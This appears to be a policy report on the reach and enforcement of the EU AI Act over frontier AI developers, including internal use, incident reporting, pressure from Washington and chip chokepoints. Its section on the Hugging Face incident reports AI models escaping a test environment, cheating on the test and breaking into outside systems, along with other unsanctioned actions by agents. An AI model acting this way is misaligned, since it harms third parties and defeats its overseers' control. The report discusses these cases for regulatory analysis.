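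Developers' conduct so far partly supports each side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the same main models in Europe and the United States, and none of them is known to have trained a separate frontier model for Europe. This supports Iradukunda's claim that splitting the model itself costs too much, but it doesn't show that European rules changed the model sold everywhere. All three companies had published policies for testing their models for severe dangers by May 2024, more than a year before the EU finished the Code. If the Code only covers what a developer already does, the developer will comply worldwide at almost no cost, without changing the model.

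A clearer sign of influence would be a developer that altered its training or held back a release worldwide because of a European requirement. In the cases above, companies changed their AI products for everyone by adding a notice, a privacy switch and a limit on one kind of image editing. Where compliance would have cost more, they added restrictions for particular countries, launched late in the EU or, in Llama's case, withheld the model from European developers.

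## Does EU law reach training and internal use, or only release?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that release models in the EU, but some duties concern work that developers do long before release. Suppose a company in California trains a frontier model, uses it internally for several months and then sells it worldwide. The Act clearly covers the European launch. Lawyers disagree about how much of the earlier work it covers and whether it would apply at all if the company never sold the model.

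The July 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk duties did not remove any duty already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still contains the compute threshold, the notification deadline, the extra duties for systemic risk, and the exemptions for research and testing.

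### From the training run to the European launch

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time in the course of business, even for free. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before the launch, and the representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years.

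How much the company has to do depends on the compute it used for training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of that in California's Senate Bill 53. The company can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

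The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. If a training run uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a constant rate over 100 days, the model passes the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at the end of the second day. The notification is then due by day 16, with 84 days of training left. A company that has reserved the chips for such a run knows the total in advance, so the two weeks could start before training does. The Commission's *General FAQ* also tells companies to notify the Commission when they are developing such a model.

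The Act's definitions give the Californian company an argument against this early deadline. The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. During training, the company could therefore say that it is not yet a provider and has no model to report. But on that reading, the words about learning in advance would matter only in unusual cases, such as further training of a model already on sale. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

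All providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this unless their model carries systemic risk. For a systemic-risk model, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
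- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattacks.

The second duty covers risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use. The fourth could require better security at a data centre in Texas. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and that the provider's duties apply from then on.

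The Act therefore requires work during training, but it does not require a licence before a company trains or sells the model. A company that released its model in the EU before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice specifies which risks to look for and how to test for them, details that Article 55 omits. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A signatory writes down in advance how it will measure these risks and what level it will accept. During training, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as each time compute passes a certain amount.

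A signatory to the Code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is the closest the Code comes to a power to stop training. But the company sets its own risk limit and judges whether it has crossed that limit, so the Code mainly obliges companies to have a standard and follow it.

Before release, the signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The signatory must protect the model's files at least against criminals and its own staff, a lower standard than protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

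The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure and five for cybersecurity. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company that doesn't yet know everything can leave gaps in its first report, but must record that the information is missing.

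Most of the leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. So did Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers had not signed.

Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the Act. Meta, which refused, must still meet the duties in Article 55 for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market, and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing also does not show that the Code changed a company's behaviour. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* observes that Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model matches measures the Code suggests, such as vetting users and giving access in stages. But Anthropic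 had its own reasons to restrict a model that was unusually good at hacking, and might have done the same without the Code.

### Months of internal use

Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The evaluator METR estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites both figures and analyses in detail whether the Act covers the period before release. It pays particular attention to models that help design or train their successors, because AI research could then speed up while people understood less and less of it. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

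On the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle, the Act covers internal use if the Californian company intends to sell the model in Europe later. The Code likewise requires the report to the AI Office to describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop or evaluate other models. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that the company never sells.

#### The case for coverage

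Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use, based on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system. A system is a model together with the software that lets people use it and lets it act, such as a chat window or access to a computer. The Act applies to a company that puts a system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. If the Californian company gives staff in its Paris office an internal coding assistant, it has arguably put a system into service in the EU.

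The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses in the EU. The Paris staff could bring the company under the Act on either ground. For example, a system in California might produce research results that the company then shares with its Paris office.

These arguments concern systems, but the duties on systemic risk apply to models. The two are connected by Recital 97, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. An internal model needs software and permissions to do useful work, so the company will nearly always have built it into a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching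 the words "placing on the market" to cover use inside a business.

The same recital exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore denies the exemption to these models, which almost certainly include any frontier model.

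Pistillo adds that excluding internal models would be odd, because the Act would still cover a company's internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on its most capable and potentially most dangerous ones.

#### The case against coverage

The main objection is that the Act's article on scope treats systems and models differently. It mentions putting systems into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Few people would say that a company places a model on the market by letting its own engineers use it. The lawyer Zhang Ying argues in a commentary for Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), that all the duties depend on release because of how the Act defines a model, a provider and placing on the market. On this reading, the EU wrote its rules for finished products, and they don't cover unreleased models.

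The case for coverage also depends heavily on recital 97. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but don't let them override its articles. Pistillo applies this rule to a different recital, which would widen the research exemption. A developer could likewise argue that recital 97 cannot turn internal use into a sale. The Commission would answer that the recital only explains what the article means.

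Even if the Commission won that argument, EU law would apply only if the company's internal use had some connection to the EU. The company could avoid that connection by keeping the model and its output away from its European staff. This would inconvenience a company with many researchers in Europe, but much less than giving up its European customers would.

#### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to models or systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer might claim this exemption for a model used for AI research. Pistillo thinks it usually would not apply, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product.

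The Act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo uses the similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats work with a chemical as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of the chemical a year. Work to improve a product or a production process is a separate category. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to behave badly so they can study the behaviour, but not a model that finds ways to train the company's next product on fewer chips.

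Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the GDPR's idea of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A discovery made out of curiosity can also end up in a product. For frontier models, the word "sole" in the exemption may matter more than these weaknesses. A company that uses its best model for research will probably also use it to write code and check security, so the exemption would not apply.

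### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol, and they were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

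Similar incidents happened elsewhere that summer. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

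The dispute is largely about Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model with the largest role was not for sale. If the exemption covers the whole episode, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to assess the risk beforehand or report the break-in afterwards.

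But the exemption covers only activity before a model enters use. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI's duties for it had begun, and a later test would not suspend them. The internal research model is harder to classify. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending when a company starts using a model internally, so it would matter whether OpenAI's staff had already been using this one and whether any of them were in the EU. A model that had only been tested would probably still be exempt.

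Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The models attacked a real company, so the Commission could argue that the test had become a real-world one. But the phrase fits awkwardly, because OpenAI had intended to keep its models in a closed environment, and the Act elsewhere uses the phrase for planned trials of high-risk systems. For those trials, the company submits a plan to the authorities and usually needs the participants' consent.

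It is also unclear whether the break-in was a "serious incident". Nobody died, and an attack on a website for sharing AI models is not obviously a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission would probably have to show serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, perhaps through the exposure of personal data. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, and OpenAI has signed the Code.

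*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but a developer whose unreleased model caused similar damage could decide it had no duty to do so. The Office might then learn of the incident only from the victim or the press.

The exemption matters even more for decisions made before an incident. According to Huxiu, safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. If the Act covers this stage, the AI Office can ask whether OpenAI assessed the risk properly; otherwise, it has no authority over the model until it is in use or on sale. Other EU law still applies during testing, and Zhang points out that a person who did what the models did would have committed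 several crimes. But those laws mostly deal with harm that has already occurred and don't require a developer to test for dangerous abilities first.

### How much of a model's life the Act covers

The answer depends mostly on whether the company plans to sell the model in Europe:

| Stage | The company will sell the model in the EU | The company will never sell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Early experiments | Exempt | Exempt |
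| Large training run | Covered in the Commission's view, though the text leaves room for dispute | Probably exempt |
| Testing before any use | Disputed | Probably exempt |
| Internal use in the EU | Probably covered | Disputed, with a good case for coverage |
| Internal use only outside the EU | Covered in the Commission's view | Probably not covered, unless someone uses its output in the EU |
| Release in the EU | Covered | Does not occur |

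If a company plans to sell a model in Europe, the Act can therefore cover nearly everything from the start of the main training run, which is more than the term "market access" suggests. But the Commission's power over the earlier stages depends on the later sale. A company that has not decided whether to launch in Europe can put off the question of which duties apply, and it may finish the training those duties were meant to influence before it decides.

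A company could also keep its strongest model for internal use, use it to develop a second model, and sell only the second one in Europe. The Act would clearly apply to the second model but perhaps not to the first. A signatory of the Code would still have to tell the AI Office, in general terms, how it planned to use other AI models to develop its product further over the next six months. The Office might therefore know about the stronger model but be unable to demand tests of it. This gap matters more as developers hand over more of their research to unreleased models.

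California can deal with internal use more directly. Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, whether or not they sell those models in California or anywhere else. But according to Zhang, most disclosure duties in American state laws begin when a company deploys a model. The EU could end the legal uncertainty by naming internal use in the AI Act, but it would still have little leverage over a company that kept a model out of Europe, unless it made sales of the company's other products conditional on how the company used the model at home.

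## Can the rules be enforced against foreign firms and their governments?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish developers for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers many questions but fined none. European and British regulators have a longer record of enforcing other digital rules against American companies. Companies with a large business in Europe usually changed something eventually, though often only for Europeans, while those with nothing to lose there could ignore the regulator. Some governments also backed down when the US government objected.

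### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission normally starts by requesting information, such as a model's technical documentation or the developer's safety reports. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can also lead to an evaluation, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

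*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate AI models. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the source code, the servers and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past 12 months.

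The European Commission can then request changes under *Article 93*. It can directly request compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative, but it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

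The last step is a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same limit applies to a developer that withholds information, denies access to a model or refuses a requested measure, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's owner, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

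If the Commission sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings.

The maximum fine, 3% of the previous year's turnover, equals about 11 days of sales and may be too small to enforce a costly rule. If a new model would raise a developer's sales by a quarter, holding it back for two months would cost 0.25 × 2/12, or 4.2% of a year's sales, which is more than the fine. A company whose sales had tripled since the previous year would pay at most 1% of its current sales. An EU ban on all the developer's models could cost it much more than a fine. If the EU provided a tenth of its revenue, the ban would cost it 10% of its revenue each year.

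Yet under the Act the Commission "requests" even a recall, and the stated penalty for refusing is a fine. A developer could in theory pay the fine and keep refusing, though the Commission could presumably fine it again.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers "a first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that an official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers just as the powers took effect. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the July break-in at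 Hugging Face.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Before the requests, the firm had found the Office very cooperative.

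Many of these questions were about copyright and the required summaries of training data, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of these summaries in early August and estimated that developers had still not published another 20 that were required.

Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) reports that the Office also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they tested models for hacking skills, how they stopped models from taking unauthorised actions, and what they did when a model escaped.

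The Commission's language became sharper in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests by 9 October. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

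In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research activities.

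In four months the Commission went from asking general questions to being close to opening a formal case. In November a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support every further step, up to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also want the EU to be able to check what developers say about their compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

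### A small office and postponed rules

The unit responsible for the most capable models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is recruiting. The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

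The Commission needs few people to send questions to 30 companies but more to evaluate a frontier model, and it needs an evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk. A shortage of evaluators would therefore limit enforcement of the safety requirements more than enforcement of the paperwork requirements.

A case might take about two years, judging by the Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI opened in January 2027 would produce a fine in early 2029, and OpenAI would probably have replaced the models in question several times by then. Christoph argues that the early platform cases still had an effect, because companies that had treated the law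 as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission started asking questions. But the team that handled those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. American officials had criticised the Act, but so had European companies. In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and others asked for a two-year pause, and the standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The postponement therefore isn't clear evidence that the American government can make the EU back down.

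The same amendments tightened the law in one respect by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of anyone without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for products, such as ChatGPT, whose developer built the underlying model, adding to the work of its small staff.

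### Pressure from Washington

The United States has pressed the EU over its digital rules since early 2025, but the Commission has mostly continued to enforce them. In August 2025 the two sides promised in a joint statement on trade to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also agreed not to make large websites pay network fees to telecoms companies, an idea it had considered but not adopted. It maintained that its existing platform laws were not up for negotiation.

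The first test came within weeks, when the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology. It delayed the decision for several days, reportedly because the EU's trade commissioner objected. It then fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day.

The US government increased its pressure after the Commission fined X in December 2025. The US trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hatred and disinformation.

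The Commission condemned the visa bans and asked Washington to explain them, but did not bar any Americans in return. Since 2023 the EU has had a law that lets it answer economic coercion with tariffs or limits on foreign services, but it had never used this law when the bans were announced.

The Commission also kept enforcing its rules. In January 2026 it opened a new investigation into X over sexualised images that users had made with Grok. In July it fined Google again, this time under the Digital Markets Act, which led to the tariff threat described earlier. In August it brought ChatGPT under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act.

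Canada faced similar pressure and gave in. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, and Canada announced two days later that it would repeal the tax. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had far more to lose than the EU. The tax was also expected to raise only a little over C$1 billion a year.

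In these cases governments gave up rules that had not yet taken effect more readily than rules they were already enforcing. The EU dropped network fees before it had proposed a law, and Canada repealed its tax before collecting anything. Governments may therefore be less likely to give up the rules for general-purpose models, which are already in force. But there are only a few cases, and an order to change a particular model would be a new demand under an existing law.

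American politics could also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of public concern about AI and data centres, and the EU hopes this will make a global agreement easier, according to Uuk. But Trump is still president and can order trade investigations.

### Pressure from developers

Developers can threaten to leave Europe. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating there if it couldn't comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Meta had told investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over a dispute about data transfers, but it also stayed.

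A developer can more plausibly withhold only its newest or most capable models. Europeans twice had limited or no access to some of the strongest models in 2026, though not because of European rules. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking skills, and in June it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to an American export order. Leicht had predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in May that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective.

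The EU's strongest sanction, ordering a developer to withdraw a model, is harder to use when the model has few substitutes. Banks and governments need the best models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If the Commission ordered the withdrawal of such a model, Europeans would lose a defensive tool, while criminals elsewhere might still have access to something similar. European businesses would also object if their American competitors could keep using it. The Commission would have reason to consider these effects even if the developer made no threats.

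So far, developers have mostly complied where it was easy. Axios reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and that Anthropic plans to offer a tool for detecting text that its models have watermarked. Neither company has had to withhold a model or change how it trains one.

### What large fines have changed

Regulators have issued fines of hundreds of millions of euros or more under the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, and the effects on companies' conduct have varied widely.

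In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The regulator also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within five months. Before the deadline, a new EU-US data agreement made such transfers legal, so Meta could continue.

But the dispute had changed American policy. EU courts had struck down two earlier data-transfer agreements because of American surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited the surveillance and gave Europeans a way to complain, which made the new agreement possible. The EU had obtained a concession from the US government itself, though mainly because thousands of companies on both sides wanted to keep transferring data.

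A second dispute with Meta shows how slow enforcement can be. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, a privacy group complained that Facebook forced its users to accept personalised advertising. The Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over this in January 2023. Meta then adopted a different legal justification, and later that year it told Europeans to accept the advertising or pay a monthly fee. The Commission ruled that this choice broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. In December Meta agreed to offer Europeans a free version that uses less of their data, starting in January 2026. This change came more than seven and a half years after the complaint and applied only in Europe.

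Apple received a €500 million fine on the same day in April 2025 for stopping app makers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Two months later it relaxed the restriction in the EU but introduced new fees for app makers that directed customers to those offers.

These fines were far below the Digital Markets Act's maximum of 10% of annual turnover. Apple's was about 0.14%. The Google fine of July 2026 was larger, at about $1 billion, but was also less than 1% of turnover. American threats may have kept the amounts down, though the Commission also had legal reasons to start low under a new law. The threat of further penalties probably mattered more to Apple and Meta than the fines, since both made changes shortly before the Commission could impose daily payments.

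### Companies out of reach

Regulators have had much less success against companies without European offices, bank accounts or customers. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition tool from billions of photos copied from the internet, including photos of Europeans. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview said European law did not apply to it, and it did not pay the fines. The Dutch regulator then began to examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which would matter if they travelled to Europe.

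Britain's Online Safety Act has met the same obstacle. The Act applies to websites with many British users, wherever the owners are. In October 2025 Ofcom, which enforces it, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan has no staff or property in Britain, and it refused to pay. It and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that the regulator was violating their right to free speech.

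Ofcom's one remedy that doesn't require a website's cooperation is to ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with it. Some websites, including Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, have blocked British users themselves without waiting for an order. Blocking can protect people in Britain who don't get around it, but it leaves the site unchanged for people elsewhere.

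OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have offices, staff and many customers in Europe, so they are not in Clearview's position. A developer might be in that position if it only published its model's files for free, or if it used its best model internally and sold nothing in Europe.

Local assets can help with enforcement even when they belong to a related company. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. The court also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and took money from them to pay X's fines. Within about six weeks X suspended the accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid the remaining fines. The Biden administration did not retaliate on Musk's behalf.

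### Apple's encrypted data

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into data stored with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts customers' online backups so that even Apple can't read them. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. The government seemed to have plenty of leverage, because Apple did business worth billions of pounds in Britain and had many employees there.

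Apple did not build the access. In February it stopped offering the setting in Britain, which weakened protection for users there but not elsewhere. It also appealed to the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance.

The US government then took Apple's side because the order could have exposed Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users.

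Britain therefore stopped trying to change the product worldwide but kept trying to change it in Britain. Its dependence on American intelligence made a long dispute unattractive.

| Case | What the company had within reach | US government's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment rules, EU | Large sales and offices | Opposed the law | Apple changed its rules in the EU but added fees |
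| Meta's advertising, EU | Large sales and offices | Opposed the law | Meta changed its service in Europe after years of dispute |
| X, Brazil | Many users, and Starlink's bank accounts | Did not retaliate at the time | X complied |
| Digital tax, Canada | Large sales | Broke off trade talks | Canada repealed the tax |
| Apple's encryption, UK | Large sales and offices | Intervened directly | Britain dropped the worldwide demand |
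| Clearview, EU | Almost nothing | Not involved | Clearview did not pay |
| 4chan, UK | Almost nothing | Criticised the law | 4chan refused to pay |

Assets and sales explain why Apple and Meta dealt with European regulators while Clearview and 4chan did not. Canada and Britain retreated because of the American government's reaction, even though the companies involved had large businesses in both countries. Both governments depended heavily on the United States.

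Whether a demand affects Americans also seems to matter. The EU asked Apple and Meta to treat Europeans differently, which the companies could do without changing anything for Americans. Britain's first order to Apple would have affected Americans too, as would a rule that changed how a developer trains its main model. But Americans had reason to fear losing their privacy under the British order, whereas they might welcome a safer model. After the July break-in, the US government would also find it harder to present every European safety demand as an attack on American business, since Hugging Face is based in New York.

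### Will the EU back down?

Leicht predicts that the EU will give in once a rule seriously burdens a frontier developer and the US government takes the developer's side. The record since 2025 counts against a broad version of this prediction. The Commission fined Google, Apple, Meta and X despite threats, and continued enforcing its rules after Washington had barred a former commissioner from the US.

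There is still reason to doubt that the rules could be enforced against the developer of a frontier model. The fines were small relative to the companies' size, the required changes were mostly confined to Europe, and neither delayed a product that the US government considered strategically important. The US government might fight much harder over a frontier model than over app store fees, and Britain's retreat over encryption suggests that a close ally may then prefer to compromise. The EU is a larger trading partner than Britain or Canada, but it also relies on the United States for its defence.

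On this evidence, the Commission will probably open formal cases and may well impose moderate fines for poor reporting or security. It is less likely to block the release of a leading model or insist on a change in training if the United States threatens serious retaliation. But nobody has tested this, and another incident that harmed Europeans could quickly make the Commission bolder.

A real test of enforcement would come if, for example, the Commission blocked a new model until the developer had fixed a danger that evaluators found, and Trump responded with tariffs. The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would not settle whether the rules can be enforced, and neither would a fine for late paperwork.

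The Commission could also avoid the confrontation by never issuing such an order. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether it feared Washington or was satisfied with what developers had done. Any binding commitments it accepted would give them some evidence. A developer that promised to run specified tests before each release, and to let the AI Office check the results, would be making a real concession. If the Commission accepted a promise to "strengthen safety processes", that would suggest it had settled for little.

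## Can control of chipmaking supplies be used as pressure?

A government that cannot make a frontier developer follow its rules may still be able to withhold the machines, materials or parts used to make AI chips. Some writers want governments that control such chokepoints to use them to stop the development of superintelligence. Others want these governments to trade their supplies for guaranteed access to American AI.

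### The supply chain of an AI chip

An American company such as Nvidia usually designs the AI chip. The design software also comes mainly from American companies, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. A factory then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, one layer at a time. It coats the wafer with photoresist (a chemical that reacts to light), projects a pattern of light onto it, washes away the areas the light has softened and etches the pattern into the surface. A modern processor needs more than 80 rounds of this. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

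The machines that project the light are the hardest part to replace. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. It also supplies about 90% of immersion machines, an older kind that prints with deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) gives these shares and puts the price of an EUV machine at $150–400 million.

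Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, explains why ASML has no rival. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Another German company, Trumpf, supplies the laser. ASML began investing in EUV in the mid-1990s, and chipmakers first used the machines for mass production around 2019. A newcomer could learn from ASML's example but would probably still need about a decade.

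Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype chipmaking machine, though ORF Middle East, a think tank, notes that it is not yet commercially viable. Participants in a discussion summarised in CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* disagreed about how far China trails in chipmaking equipment, and some thought the gap was closer to two years than ten.

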